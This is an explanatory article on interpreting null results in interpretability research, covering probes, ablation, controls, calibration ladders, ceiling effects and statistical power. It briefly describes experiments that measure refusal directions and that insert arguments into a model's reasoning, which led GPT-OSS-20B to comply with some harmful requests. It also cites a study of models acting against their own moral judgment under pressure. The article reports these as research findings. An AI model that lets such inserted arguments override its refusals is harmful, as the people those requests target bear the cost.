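# Explaining null results in interpretability research with sequential falsification tests

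## What a null result in interpretability leaves open

Interpretability research studies what happens inside a trained neural network. Much of it involves looking for something specific, such as a representation of a grammatical category, a direction in the model's internal state that goes with refusing a request, or a component the model needs for a task. A null result is an outcome that does not differ from the baseline the researchers chose. It may mean that the thing is not there, or that the method would have missed it even if it were there, and the measurement can be the same in both cases.

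When a simple classifier trained on a language model's internal states predicts a property of the input no better than chance, the model may still represent that property. *Before the Choice* (2026) tested whether a model's internal states carry information about the option the model does not take. The study preregistered its criteria, and its main comparison used 293 pairs of items from 200 families, which met the standard for a sufficient sample. The model had also passed a check that it could do the task. The classifier still scored close to chance, far below a baseline built from the text and the observed choice. The study recorded its hypothesis as not met and noted two possible explanations: either the internal states did not make the information accessible under the tested conditions, or the instrument could not read information that was there. This distinction led to a follow-up experiment.

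### What researchers measure and what they change

A language model processes text through a stack of layers. Each layer computes a long list of numbers, called activations, for each token (a word or part of a word). In a transformer, the design behind most current language models, each layer adds its output to a running total called the residual stream, which starts as an encoding of the input. A researcher who inspects the residual stream has to pick a layer and a token position, and a bad pick is one possible cause of a null result.

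A probe is a small classifier or regression that researchers train on activations to predict a property. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), gives the standard linear form, which multiplies the activations by learned weights, adds a constant, and converts the result into a prediction. For a yes-or-no property, this means finding one direction in activation space and measuring how far along it each example lies. If the probe does well on examples it was not trained on, the property is decodable. A nonlinear probe, typically a network with one hidden layer, can detect properties encoded in more complex ways, but the probe itself may be computing the property from other cues.

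Probes only observe. An intervention changes the activations and then looks at whether the model's behaviour changes. The later sections deal with three sorts:

- Ablation takes something out. Researchers may set a component's output to zero or to its average, or delete a single direction w from the activations h, which leaves h − (h·w / w·w) w.
- Activation patching swaps in activations from a run on a different input and measures how far the output shifts.
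- Steering adds a multiple of a vector, giving h + αv, where v is often the difference between the average activations on two contrasting sets of prompts and α sets the strength.

Single neurons tend to respond to several unrelated things, which makes them awkward units to probe or ablate. Researchers therefore train a second network, called a sparse autoencoder, to rebuild the model's activations from a large dictionary of candidate features, using only a few at a time. Each feature gives them a direction to inspect, ablate or steer.

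*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two approaches to interpreting a network. Reverse engineering breaks the network into parts and then tries to find out what each part does. Concept-based work starts with a concept the researcher supplies and looks for something in the network that corresponds to it. Probing is concept-based, so a null result also leaves open the possibility that the model handles the task with concepts other than the one the researcher thought of.

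### The rival explanations

The researcher in the example wants to conclude that the property is absent. Any other account of her 50 percent is a rival explanation. Most of the rivals that come up in interpretability are variants of these:

- The instrument could not have detected the effect, even a large one.
- The sample was too small, or the labels too noisy, for an effect of realistic size to stand out.
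- The information sits at another layer, token position or component.
- The information is at the right place but in a form the probe cannot pick up, such as a curved arrangement that no single straight direction separates.
- The intervention did not do what its designers intended. It removed too little, or it damaged something else along the way.

*When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?* (Hai and Li, 2026) describes an auditor who has to certify that a language model does not encode gender stereotypes. Hai and Li score her probe by AUC, the probability that it ranks a random example of one class above a random example of the other, so 0.5 is guessing and 1.0 is perfect. On matched pairs such as "He is a doctor" and "She is a doctor", the AUC is 1.0. On a realistic corpus where about seven sentences in ten mention no demographic attribute, it drops to 0.70. On a hundred sentences with sparser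 markers it is 0.55, which she cannot distinguish from guessing. The model is the same in all three tests, but the share of inputs carrying any evidence changed and, in the last test, so did the number of sentences. Had she run only the last test, she might have certified the model as clean. Hai and Li hold that she should report such a result as "underpowered", meaning that the study had too little chance of detecting the effect, and not as "unbiased".

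The auditor is a constructed example, but experiments on six open-weight models support it: AUCs near 1.0 on matched pairs fell to between 0.55 and 0.75 in more realistic text. The paper also addresses the problem of form. When two classes lie on a curved surface, a linear probe uses the straight-line distance between them, and strong curvature caps that distance however far apart they are along the surface.

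Unchanged behaviour after an ablation is also ambiguous, because the model may never have needed the information or the information may still be there. *Refit the Probe* (2026) argues that ablating a single direction does not test whether the model needs the information, because the ablation can leave behind what the probe had picked up. Barez and colleagues describe the opposite problem, in which an attempt to erase one concept disturbs others.

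### Controls and repair tests

Laboratory scientists use controls to interpret null results. A chemist testing samples for an enzyme also runs the assay on a tube to which she has added the enzyme. This is a positive control, a case where the effect is known to exist. She also tests a tube without the enzyme as a negative control. If the assay detects nothing in the positive control, she can't conclude that the other samples lack the enzyme.

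The same logic applies to model internals. Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *Calibrating Interpretability Instruments Before Trusting Their Verdicts*, measured how strongly various directions project onto a "moral subspace", a small set of directions extracted from moral content. At one token position in the model OLMo-3-7B-Instruct, directions that were moral by construction scored below the level that random directions could reach. Because the method failed on this known case, a low score there for any other direction was not evidence that the direction was absent. Reblitz-Richardson concluded that the position was invalid for this test.

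*Principled Under Pressure* (2026) builds both controls into a single scale. The study tests whether language models act against their own moral judgment when a scenario gives them an incentive to. The lowest level of the scale is noise, measured as the disagreement between a model's judgment and the same judgment under a paraphrased question. The second level is the gap between judgment and action on twin scenarios with the pressure removed, and the third is the measurement itself. At the top level, the system prompt orders the model to commit the violation, which forces a gap. A gap near zero is informative because the top level shows what the instrument returns when a gap exists. The paper notes that on one model the forced case also replaces a default system prompt, so it shows the instrument's range but is not a like-for-like comparison.

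The usual negative control for probes is a control task. Researchers shuffle the labels, train the same kind of probe on them, and subtract its accuracy from the real probe's. The difference is called selectivity. *Refit the Probe* did this on small models trained on formal tasks such as parity (whether a sequence holds an odd or even number of ones). On parity, the control probes averaged between 0.498 and 0.502, and the real ones scored 0.9997 or higher. *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (2026) uses directions that are not trained on the scored data, and it adds a control that randomises the direction itself. The two controls differed more in their spread than in their averages, so a researcher who looked only at averages could misjudge how unusual a given score is. A negative control that resembles the tested direction in everything except the property at issue is a matched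 null.

Negative controls mostly protect against false positives. For a null result, they fix the baseline but do not show that the method could have scored above it. *Does the way we write a theory change the program* (2026), which studies how the format of a written theory affects the code a language model produces from it, is a fair example from outside interpretability. Its registered negative controls were meant to rule out positive results produced by the apparatus itself, but its matching procedure had a weakness that, as the paper acknowledges, counts against its null result as much as against its one positive finding.

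A positive control shows that the method works in at least one case, but it can leave open whether something went wrong in the study at hand. Researchers can check this with a repair test, in which they remove the suspected fault from the original study and run it again. If the effect now appears, the fault was hiding it and the claim that the effect is absent was wrong. If the null result persists, that fault does not explain it.

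In *Refit the Probe*, linear probes recovered the target well in models trained with one kind of supervision but poorly in models trained with another. The information might still have been there in nonlinear form, so the study repeated the analysis with a one-hidden-layer probe. On the transformer that had scored poorly, accuracy fell from 0.560 to 0.525 at the second layer and from 0.572 to 0.517 at the third, so the more flexible probe recovered nothing extra. This is persuasive because the new probe also succeeded on the models where the linear probe had, scoring 0.969 against the linear probe's 0.961 on a transformer and 0.852 against 0.804 on Mamba, a different architecture. Without this positive control, the low scores could have meant that the new probe was broken.

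A chain is a series of such tests, each aimed at one rival explanation. *What Would Falsify It?* (2026) pairs rival explanations with controls for claims about how models explain themselves. For instance, a researcher who wants to go from "a direction recovers this variable" to "the model uses this variable" has to address the possibility that the variable is "encoded but inert". The matching control is a direction fitted to shuffled labels, or a random one with the same statistical profile as the activations. The claim fails if intervening on the control direction changes behaviour as much as intervening on the original one.

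"Sequential falsification" describes this practice but is not the name of an established protocol. Papers that follow it use the terms positive-control ladders, validity gates or specificity controls. The practice also differs from sequential analysis in statistics, where researchers examine data as they accumulate and need rules for when they may stop. Huang, Jin and colleagues (2025) use the phrase in the statistical sense in *Automated Hypothesis Validation with Agentic Sequential Falsifications*. In their system, POPPER, language-model agents run successive experiments to test a single null hypothesis. The system converts each p-value into an e-value, a number whose expected value is at most 1 if the null hypothesis is true, and multiplies the e-values together until the product passes a threshold. In a worked example on whether the gene ZAP70 regulates an immune signal, the product was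 0.5 after the first round and 30.78 after the fourth. POPPER's experiments all address the same question, while each test in an interpretability chain checks for a different fault, so the chain's results cannot be multiplied into one figure.

### Absent, unused, or not shown

A null result can lead to three different conclusions, which papers easily confuse. The first is that the model lacks the property. The second is that the model has the property but does not use it. The third and weakest is that the study has not shown the property to be present, which leaves open whether the model has it or uses it.

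A probe at chance directly supports only the weakest. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025), a study of image models that count objects, shows how far the others can come apart from probe scores. In the final layer, probes decoded the count accurately from the tokens covering the objects, yet patching those tokens no longer affected the model's answer. In the middle layers probes recovered little about the count, and patching the same kind of token flipped the answer. Our researcher with her 50 percent could be looking at the middle-layer situation. (Patching alone does not settle what those tokens carry. They may hold the count in a form the probe misses, or pass on some intermediate signal.)

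Claiming that information is "present but unused" requires both a successful probe and an intervention that changes nothing. The second is itself a null result, open to the same rival explanations. In three models, *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing* (2026) ablated directions that predicted whether the model would give up its answer under pressure. Ablating a direction with a probe score of 0.632, clearly better than its shuffled-label baseline, had no effect on behaviour, and neither did ablating one at 0.710. Ablating one at 0.778 cut the rate of changed answers by 4.8 percentage points. The paper takes the 0.632 case to show that a direction can carry information without being used. That distinction is logically sound, but the pattern would also fit if the weaker directions were poor estimates and ablating them failed to remove what the model uses.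 Barez and colleagues also suggest that a redundant copy or an alternative pathway could keep the behaviour going after the ablation.

A null result is better evidence that a model doesn't use a feature if the same intervention changes the model's output when applied to related features. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) split activations into features with a sparse autoencoder and ranked them twice, by how closely they aligned with a probe and by how sensitive the model's output was to them. Ablating features that ranked high on both lists flipped the output far more often than ablating equally large sets of random features or features that ranked high only on probe alignment. The features high on both lists act as a positive control because they show that ablation can change this model's behaviour.

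Barez and colleagues list inferring "not encoded" from low probe accuracy among the inappropriate uses of probing. *Excess Separability* (2026) calls a negative probe result weak evidence of absence, because it shows only that the property is not linearly decodable where the activations were extracted. So a researcher whose probe performs at chance can conclude only that a linear probe, at this layer and token position and with this many examples, did not recover the property. She can drop one of those qualifications each time she rules out a rival explanation.

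## Could the measurement have detected the effect?

If the instrument could not have detected the effect, however large it was, the other explanations for a null result are irrelevant. Clinical trials that avoid this problem have assay sensitivity, which the US Food and Drug Administration guideline *E 10 Choice of Control Group and Related Issues in Clinical Trials* (2001) defines as a trial's ability to distinguish an effective treatment from a less effective or ineffective one. When a new drug does no better than a placebo, either the drug does not work or the trial could not have shown that it does.

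When a clinical trial finds that patients on one treatment do better than patients on another, the result also shows that the trial could detect a difference between the treatments. A null result doesn't show this. The guideline recommends a three-arm trial, in which some patients get the new drug, some get a placebo, and some get a drug with a record of working, as a positive control. The FDA lists depression, anxiety and angina among the conditions for which even well-controlled trials do not reliably distinguish standard treatments from placebo.

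Safety trials are a closer parallel to much interpretability work, because their sponsors hope for a null result. According to the guideline, a trial meant to show that a drug does not cause some side effect should ordinarily include a treatment that does cause it. The guideline also notes that researchers who hope to find a difference have a strong incentive to remove errors, since most errors hide differences, while those who hope to find none have less incentive. A team that wants to certify that a model does not encode a stereotype has this weaker incentive.

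For a probe, the equivalent of the third arm is a property that the model is known to represent, read at the same layer and token position and from the same number of examples. For an ablation, it is a component whose removal is known to change the model's behaviour. Past success with the same kind of probe on another model helps, but the guideline suggests a limit, because it counts earlier trials only if the new trial matches their design and was run without problems.

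A null result needs a positive control even when particular faults have been ruled out. *Does the way we write a theory change the program* checked its null result for two artefacts and found neither. Its main measure was a ratio that would have been distorted if the divisor had hit a preset minimum, which happened in none of 80 cases. The scores were also not all at the lowest possible value. However, the study ran no positive control, so, as the paper acknowledges, the smallest effect it could have detected is unknown.

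### The calibration ladder

Reblitz-Richardson turned the three-arm idea into a scale for directions inside a model, which the methods paper calls a calibration ladder. The companion study, *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026), used the ladder to investigate whether a model's decision to refuse a request draws on its representation of morality. The geometric part of that question is whether the direction associated with refusal lies inside the moral subspace.

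The moral subspace comes from three datasets of moral stories, fables and everyday moral judgments. For each one, Reblitz-Richardson subtracted the average activations on neutral text from the average activations on moral text. The three resulting directions span the subspace. The refusal direction is a difference of the same kind, between requests the model refuses and requests it answers. The score of any direction v is the share of its length that falls inside the subspace:

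score(v) = ‖Pv‖ / ‖v‖

Here P is the projection onto the subspace. A direction wholly inside scores 1, and a direction at right angles to it scores 0. On its own, a score of 0.14 tells us very little. The ladder supplies the values to compare it with, which for OLMo-3-7B-Instruct at layer 16 are these:

1. **Floor.** A direction drawn with no preference for any part of the space scores about √(k/d), where k is the dimension of the subspace and d that of the activations. With 3 dimensions out of 4,096, that is about 0.03.
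2. **Matched null.** Real activations vary much more along some directions than others, so the floor is too easy to beat. Reblitz-Richardson therefore drew random directions with the same covariance as the activations and scored those. Their 95th percentile was 0.26, and a direction has to beat it by a further 0.05 to count as moral.
3. **Measurement.** The refusal direction scored 0.14.
4. **Positive control.** Reblitz-Richardson held out each of the three moral directions in turn and projected it onto the span of the other two. The scores were 0.52, 0.56 and 0.64.

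Reblitz-Richardson fixed the null before projecting the refusal direction, so the result could not influence the threshold it was tested against.

Known moral directions scored at least twice the null, while the refusal direction scored about half of it. A researcher would want this positive control before claiming absence, because it shows that the method can detect moral directions taken from the tokens of the text. But the refusal direction comes from a control token just before the model's reply, so the positive control is less direct evidence that a moral direction from that token would also have scored high.

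Reblitz-Richardson also tested a direction for the speaker's persona, which scored 0.51, just under the positive control. So a high score would not have proved that a direction was moral, which weakens positive findings more than null results.

### When random directions outscore the positive control

The ladder failed when Reblitz-Richardson moved the whole measurement to that control token, the last token the model reads before it starts to answer. The held-out moral directions scored between 0.40 and 0.47 there, below the matched null's 95th percentile of 0.557. Reblitz-Richardson declared the position invalid because a low score there could not show that the effect was absent.

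The cause is how little room the activations use at that token. Suppose we collect activations there from many prompts and measure their variance λ along each principal axis. The participation ratio is

PR = (Σλ)² / Σλ²

The participation ratio estimates how many dimensions the activations effectively occupy. If four axes have a variance of 1 each and the rest have none, the ratio is 16/4, or 4. If the four variances are 97, 1, 1 and 1, it is 10,000/9,412, or about 1.06, since nearly all the variation runs along one axis.

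The participation ratio is 14.7 at OLMo-3's control token, compared with an average of 40.4 over the tokens of the text. A random direction that matches the activations at the control token is therefore confined to about 15 dimensions, and the moral subspace takes up three of them. A typical score for such a direction is roughly √(3/14.7), or 0.45. This raises the random baseline to about the same score as the moral directions, which are the positive control.

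That formula is only a rough guide. In the companion paper, Reblitz-Richardson cites 0.45 and 0.557 as independent estimates that agree on the width of the channel. The methods paper more carefully treats them as a check that the numbers are about the right size, since one is a typical value and the other a 95th percentile. The comparison between the null and the positive control does not depend on the formula.

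Reblitz-Richardson made that comparison at several positions. Two of the models, OLMo-3-Think and GPT-OSS-20B, write out their reasoning before they answer, so their reasoning text is another place to measure.

| Model and position | Positive control | Matched null, 95th percentile | Could a low score show absence? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-3-7B-Instruct, text tokens | 0.52–0.64 | 0.26 | Yes |
| OLMo-3-7B-Instruct, control token | 0.40–0.47 | 0.557 | No |
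| OLMo-3-Think, instruction token | 0.40 | 0.15 | Yes |
| OLMo-3-Think, reasoning text | 0.22 | 0.40 | No |
| GPT-OSS-20B, instruction token | 0.46 | 0.32 | Yes |
| GPT-OSS-20B, reasoning text | 0.57 | 0.64 | No |

For both reasoning models, the measurement works at one position and fails at another within the same runs. Looking only at the positive control would have been misleading, because GPT-OSS-20B's moral directions score higher in the reasoning text than at the instruction token, but the null rises by more.

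A researcher can still compare two directions from the same position, even if that position fails. On OLMo-3, the cosine between the refusal direction and a direction for moral judgment was 0.10, against a null 95th percentile of 0.41. (A cosine of 1 means that two directions coincide, and 0 that they are at right angles.) Reblitz-Richardson reads this as active separation between the two decisions, but the evidence seems too weak for that. The two directions are no more aligned than chance would make them, and a rough calculation from the null suggests that about a third of random pairs in so narrow a channel would have a cosine that small. Evidence of active separation would require a cosine below the low end of the null, and Reblitz-Richardson compares it only with the high end.

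### Saturated nulls

A matched null can also fail because, in many language models, one or two of an activation's thousands of dimensions vary far more than the rest. Reblitz-Richardson found that a single dimension accounted for 59 percent of the variance in Qwen2.5-7B and 32 percent in Llama-3.1-8B. The largest dimension in OLMo-3 accounted for 1.4 percent.

Random directions that match Qwen's activations nearly all point along its one dominant dimension. The moral subspace also has a component along that dimension, so these random directions fall almost entirely inside the subspace. The 95th percentile of the null distribution was 0.92 on Qwen, 0.36 on Llama and 0.26 on OLMo-3. With the extra margin of 0.05, a direction on Qwen would have to score 0.97 to count as moral. A researcher who applied the test without checking the null distribution would get null results for almost any direction,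 including those that lie largely in the subspace.

The usual fix is to standardise the data by dividing each dimension by its standard deviation, so that none can dominate, and then recompute both the directions and the null. In Reblitz-Richardson's data, this raised the participation ratio from 1.0 to 39 on Qwen and from 1.5 to 89 on Llama. OLMo-3, which had no dominant dimension to begin with, serves as a check that standardisation does not itself create results. The conclusion for that model was the same before and after.

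Standardisation does not help at the control token, where the largest dimension carries only 0.2 percent of the variance and the null stays at 0.52 after rescaling. The channel is narrow because the activations vary in few directions, and rescaling each dimension does not change that.

A second repair removes every dimension that holds more than 5 percent of the variance. On one comparison, the two repairs led to opposite conclusions. After standardisation, the refusal direction scored 0.20, above control directions at 0.10. After removal, it scored 0.21, below control directions at 0.45 to 0.55. The conclusions differed because the control scores changed, while the refusal score barely moved. The repairs disagreed in the same way on Llama. Reblitz-Richardson concludes that in such a case the subspace is degenerate and the researcher should change the prompt format or the token position instead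 of choosing a null. That seems right, since a researcher who could choose the repair could also choose the conclusion. Even when standardisation appears to work, it flattens real differences in variance along with the artefacts.

### Outcomes with no room to move

A measurement can also lose its sensitivity because the outcome is already as high or as low as it can go. The FDA guideline lists the clinical version of this problem as one cause of lost assay sensitivity. If patients tend to get better without treatment, a drug has no room to improve them further.

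Reblitz-Richardson ran into this when patching activations between matched harmful and harmless requests and measuring how far the model's state moved along the refusal direction. On OLMo-3 the patch produced a clear shift of −0.083. On Llama the shifts went in both directions, with a median of +0.029 and a standard deviation of 0.31, which made the patch look broken.

Reblitz-Richardson checked a second outcome that the same patch should affect, the model's moral judgment of the request. That judgment shifted coherently, with a confidence interval that excluded zero, so the patch was having some effect. The problem was more likely the refusal outcome, because Llama already refused the harmful requests 83 to 100 percent of the time. The scatter also grew as the requests became more severe, as one would expect from a ceiling effect. Reblitz-Richardson used saved data to establish, before committing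 to a rerun, that a larger sample would not have helped.

This second-outcome check is cheap, and it catches a patch that does nothing. It can't show that the first outcome was able to respond, which here rests on the separate evidence about the ceiling. (The choice of layer turned out to matter as well.)

With GPT-OSS-20B, a ceiling effect produced a null result that later proved wrong. The experiment inserted an argument into the model's reasoning before it answered. Arguments that a harmless request was dangerous made the model refuse in all 7 cases, but arguments that a harmful request was acceptable made it comply in 0 out of 7. Deliberation seemed to push the model only towards refusal, and the statistic for this asymmetry was at its maximum, with a confidence interval of zero width. The zero width was a warning sign, because resampling seven identical outcomes always gives the same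 result. A result of 0 out of 7 is compatible with a true rate of up to about 43 percent.

The model also refused the two sets of requests to different degrees at the start. It was already refusing the harmful ones as firmly as the measure could record, while the harmless ones had plenty of room to move towards refusal. The standard remedy is to test borderline requests that the model refuses about half the time, but only 5.6 percent of items fell in the middle range for GPT-OSS-20B, so Reblitz-Richardson used a series of increasingly strong arguments instead. The strong ones made the model comply with 6 out of 10 harmful requests, and with 5 out of 10 when the test was repeated. These samples are tiny, but they are enough to show that the model does not always refuse harmful requests.

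In the graded experiment, Reblitz-Richardson also measured movement along the refusal direction, to look for changes too small to alter the model's answer. There was movement, but it was as large along about one in five random directions. The more sensitive measure had picked up something that was not specific to refusal, so Reblitz-Richardson went back to using the model's actual answers.

An outcome can also get stuck at the bottom of its range. In *One Mistake, Three Layers*, Rahimimovassagh, Brown and colleagues (2026) studied Boltz-1, a model that predicts the joint structure of proteins and the molecules that bind to them. They trained probes at each of its 48 layers to identify the residues that line a binding pocket. To test whether this information appears later in the network for unfamiliar proteins, they sorted their targets into four groups by whether the protein family and the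 pocket resembled anything in the training data. For each group they looked for the onset, the first of five consecutive layers where the probe beat a threshold derived from shuffled labels.

Every group beat its threshold at all 48 layers, so the onset was the first layer in all four groups, and the planned comparison between familiar and unfamiliar targets gave a difference of exactly zero. Because an onset cannot come before the first layer, this comparison could not have detected an effect of familiarity on when the information appears. Rahimimovassagh and colleagues reported their main measure as uninformative.

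The researchers had a backup measure, which they had chosen after inspecting only one of the four groups. It is the first layer at which a group reaches 90 percent of its eventual improvement over its first-layer score. This measure had room to vary, and in the main analysis it was layers 14, 15 and 17 for three of the groups and layer 22 for familiar proteins with unfamiliar pockets. That group was also the last to reach the threshold in two further analyses with different inputs, though the layer numbers have no confidence intervals. Declaring a backup in advance is good practice, because researchers who look for a new measure only after the first has failed can usually find one that shows a difference.

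### When the positive control fails

A positive control can go wrong like any other experiment. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) gives an unusually clear example in a test of sparse autoencoder features. The study trained autoencoders on two layers each of two small language models, Pythia-160M and Pythia-410M. It labelled each feature with the token that most disproportionately came next when the feature was active. For example, a feature that is usually active just before "river" would be labelled "river".

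The researchers then tested whether the feature helps the model predict that token in particular. They removed the feature's contribution from the activations, and the feature passed if the model's predictions worsened reliably more where the token came next than where it didn't. Of 405 strongly associated features, 45 percent passed, compared with 0.5 percent of control features that had other labels but were active about as often and as strongly.

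That leaves 55 percent with no specific effect. Those features may not help predict their tokens, or the test may have missed their help. To measure how much the test misses, the researchers needed directions certain to matter for a given token. They used the gradient of the token's score, the direction in activation space that raises that score fastest, and ablated it in the same way.

| Model and layer | Gradient directions detected | Gradient directions with the wrong sign | Features that passed |
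|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M, layer 4 | 0.79 | 0.00 | 0.24 |
| Pythia-160M, layer 8 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.54 |
| Pythia-410M, layer 16 | 0.55 | 0.19 | 0.58 |
| Pythia-410M, layer 8 | 0.07 | 0.93 | 0.42 |

The wrong sign means that ablating the direction damaged predictions of its own token less than predictions elsewhere. This happened in 93 percent of cases at layer 8 of Pythia-410M. Ablating the gradient therefore did not have the effect that was supposed to make it a known positive, so the 0.07 beside that figure does not measure the test's sensitivity. The same test passed 42 percent of the real features at that layer and only 2 percent of their matched controls, so it did detect some difference between them. Its sensitivity at that layer is unknown, not necessarily low.

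*Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* relies on the positive control only for Pythia-160M, because the wrong sign never occurred there. Across the two layers tested in that model, the test detected 90 percent of the gradient directions and passed 40 percent of the features. If useful features were as easy to detect as gradient directions, correcting for missed detections would raise the share of useful features from 40 to about 44 percent. Missed detections would then explain only a little of the null result.

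The gradient is the direction in which the token's score changes fastest, and the researchers estimated it on the same text they used for the test. An ordinary feature with a real but modest effect would be harder to detect. The researchers also report that they chose the two valid settings using the same score that measures detection, so the 90 percent detection rate depends on that choice.

For Pythia-410M, the features that failed the test may have no specific role, or they may have one that the test missed, and the positive control doesn't distinguish between these possibilities. The results for the features that passed are more reliable, because those features beat their matched controls whether or not the gradient worked.

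The researchers also activated features in places where they are normally silent, and 100 of the 222 features that had failed the ablation test then had a specific effect. Some of those effects may be spurious, because this intervention had no matched controls. Even so, one ablation is not enough to call a feature irrelevant. Under the rule in *What Would Falsify It?*, a negative result supports only "not established", and only for the intervention, site, outcome and strength tested.

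A positive control can also succeed and still give too much confidence if the known effect is much easier to detect than the one in question. Rahimimovassagh and colleagues tested their onset rule on artificial data with a signal planted at a known stage. An earlier version of the rule, which required three consecutive layers above the threshold, located a strong signal exactly. But when they planted a weak signal at stage 20, in data where neighbouring layers were correlated as they are in real networks, the rule placed it at stage 1. Testing only the strong signal would have missed this error. Requiring five consecutive layers fixed it.

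A positive control should also test the same level as the conclusion it supports. *Not all generalisation failures can be bought back* (2026), a study of emotion in audio that includes physiological measurements, ran its positive controls on individual participants because its conclusion was about individuals. A control that succeeded only on the group average would not have supported that conclusion. The study also cleaned artefacts out of its recordings, which made a known effect easier to detect but did not strengthen the effect of interest. This is better evidence for a null result than a single passing control. The individual-level null result was still uninformative, because with 30 trials per person the study could not have detected an effect of any plausible size.

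### How far to trust the ladder

Reblitz-Richardson developed the ladder in one research programme, on a small panel of open-weight models, and nobody has yet validated it elsewhere. Most of the failures described above appeared on only one or two models. Reblitz-Richardson used OLMo-3 to work out the problem with the control token, where the moral directions fell below the null. The saturated null affected Qwen and Llama, and the misleading result of 0 out of 7 came from GPT-OSS-20B.

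The method may also reject usable positions. Reblitz-Richardson first distrusted any position with a participation ratio below 30. This cut-off did not work for small samples, because 64 examples can never give a ratio above 63 and even a usable position may fall below 30. The revised rule compares the ratio with what the same activations would give if their dimensions were uncorrelated. All four models' control tokens came out at 4 to 8 percent of that reference, so the rule flags all four. But at GPT-OSS-20B's control token, the moral directions used as the positive control scored 0.53, slightly above the null of 0.48, so the participation ratio alone would have ruled out a usable position. Reblitz-Richardson therefore treats the ratio as a warning and uses the positive control to decide whether a position is usable. Nobody has tested the rule on a collection of narrow positions where a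 direction is known to be present, so it is unknown how often the warning is false in general.

There is no estimate of the opposite error either. The methods paper describes the failures that Reblitz-Richardson caught, so it would not include a measurement that returned a plausible number and was never rechecked. At least one such number was published. An earlier paper from the same programme reported that a measure of fragility differed by a factor of 7 to 15 between a model's late and early layers, but the factor fell to about 2 after a correction for the scale of the activations. A fresh reading of the results after publication revealed the error, and Reblitz-Richardson does not claim that the written protocol would have caught it.

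## Was the sample large enough and the data clean enough?

A measurement that passes its positive control may still miss a smaller effect. A study's ability to detect a smaller effect depends mainly on how many independent examples it used and how noisy they were. Researchers can estimate both, often without running the model again.

### Power and the minimum detectable effect

The power of a test is the probability that it detects an effect of a given size. With 400 test items, a probe whose true accuracy is 0.60 has about a 98 percent chance of scoring significantly better than a coin toss. If its true accuracy is 0.55, the chance is about 52 percent. Because power depends on the effect size, calling a study "well powered" means little without specifying one.

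The minimum detectable effect is the smallest true effect that a test would detect with a chosen probability, called its power and usually set at 80 percent. For a two-sided test at the 5 percent level, it is about 2.8 standard errors, where the standard error is the typical distance between an estimate and the true value due to sampling alone. An estimate is significant if it lies at least 1.96 standard errors from zero. If the true effect were exactly that large, half of all estimates would fall short of that threshold. For 80 percent of estimates to reach it, the true effect must be another 0.84 standard errors larger, for a total of 2.80.

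If a probe guesses on a balanced yes-or-no property, its accuracy over n items has a standard error of √(0.25/n). With 400 items that is 0.025, so the minimum detectable effect is 7 percentage points. With 50 items the minimum is 20 points. In Hai and Li's example, the auditor's probe had an AUC of 0.55 on a hundred sentences. If half the sentences belonged to each class, she would have missed even a true AUC of 0.66 about one time in five.

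These figures assume that the researcher knows the standard error of the whole procedure, which a textbook formula can greatly underestimate. *Not all generalisation failures can be bought back* tested whether the electrical activity of a listener's brain (EEG) tracked that listener's own ratings of music. The analysis had to learn this relation from many EEG features at once. To measure how much sensitivity was lost as a result, the researchers planted associations of known strength in artificial data with the same covariance as the recordings, then ran the same analysis on it. The textbook column below applies to two variables chosen in advance.

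| True correlation | Observations needed, textbook formula | Observations needed, full analysis | Detection rate with 30 observations, full analysis |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 47 | 314 | 10% |
| 0.30 | 85 | 564 | 7% |
| 0.20 | 194 | 1,364 | 6% |
| 0.10 | 783 | 4,888 | 4% |

Each listener supplied only about 30 observations, and the full analysis needed six to seven times as many observations as the formula gives. The analysis would have missed a correlation of 0.40 roughly nine times out of ten, so the researchers put the limit of detection at about 0.5 and drew no conclusion about weaker associations. The null result had looked sound because only 9 of 248 tests on individual listeners were significant, where chance alone would produce about 12, and the positive control had passed for 29 of the 31 listeners.

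Researchers can run the same check in a probing study by adding a signal of known strength to stored activations and counting how often the probe detects it.

Some papers calculate power after the fact by treating the observed effect as the true one. This "observed power" only restates the p-value. A result with p = 0.05 always has an observed power of about 50 percent, and one with p = 0.50 always has about 10 percent. Every null result therefore looks underpowered by this measure, regardless of sample size.

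A useful power calculation takes the effect size from data other than those that gave the null result. *Not all generalisation failures can be bought back* did this with a second set of recordings, in which 75 people heard tones either while performing a task or passively. The tones produced clear responses in heart rate and pupil size during the task, but no detectable response in either during passive listening. If the passive responses had been as large as those during the task, the group test would almost certainly have detected them. The null result therefore supports the conclusion that the responses are smaller, or absent, when the listener has no task.

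### What a null result rules out

To show that an effect is too small to matter, researchers use an equivalence test. They decide in advance on the smallest effect that would matter, then check whether they can reject every effect at least that large. They usually compute a 90 percent confidence interval and see whether it lies entirely within the chosen bounds. The level is 90 percent because the procedure combines two one-sided tests at 5 percent, one against each bound.

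Suppose a probe scores 0.52 on 400 independent items, where guessing would give 0.50. The 90 percent interval runs from about 0.479 to 0.561, which rules out a gain of 10 points over chance but not a gain of 5. An ordinary significance test gives p = 0.42, which doesn't distinguish between the two. Ruling out the 5-point gain at the same observed accuracy would take about 750 items. The researcher also has to choose which gain to rule out before seeing the interval, because afterward she could pick one just outside it.

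The confidence interval shows which effect sizes the data exclude, while the minimum detectable effect describes only the design. *Outcome Monitors* (Panthi and Abdelfattah, 2026) illustrates the difference, although it is not interpretability research. It tested software that checks the output of each external tool a language-model agent calls. When the output breaks an expected pattern, the software attaches a warning that lists other tools the agent could try. In one test, where the fault was a set of totals that did not add up, the agent completed 35 of 50 tasks both with and without the warnings.

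The average effect was zero, but 18 of the 50 tasks changed outcome, nine for the better and nine for the worse. In a paired comparison with no net difference, the standard error is roughly the square root of the number of changed pairs, divided by the total number of pairs, which here is √18/50, or 8.5 points. Multiplying by 2.8 gives a minimum detectable effect of about 24 points, close to the 23 that Panthi and Abdelfattah report. The 95 percent interval runs from about −17 to +17. So the design would often have missed an effect of 20 points, although the observed data make an effect that large unlikely.

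Panthi and Abdelfattah also found no difference when the tools worked properly. The agents completed 74 of 114 tasks both with and without the monitor, and only ten tasks changed outcome, so the interval is about ±5 points. Reporting both results only as "no difference" would hide that one is three times as precise as the other.

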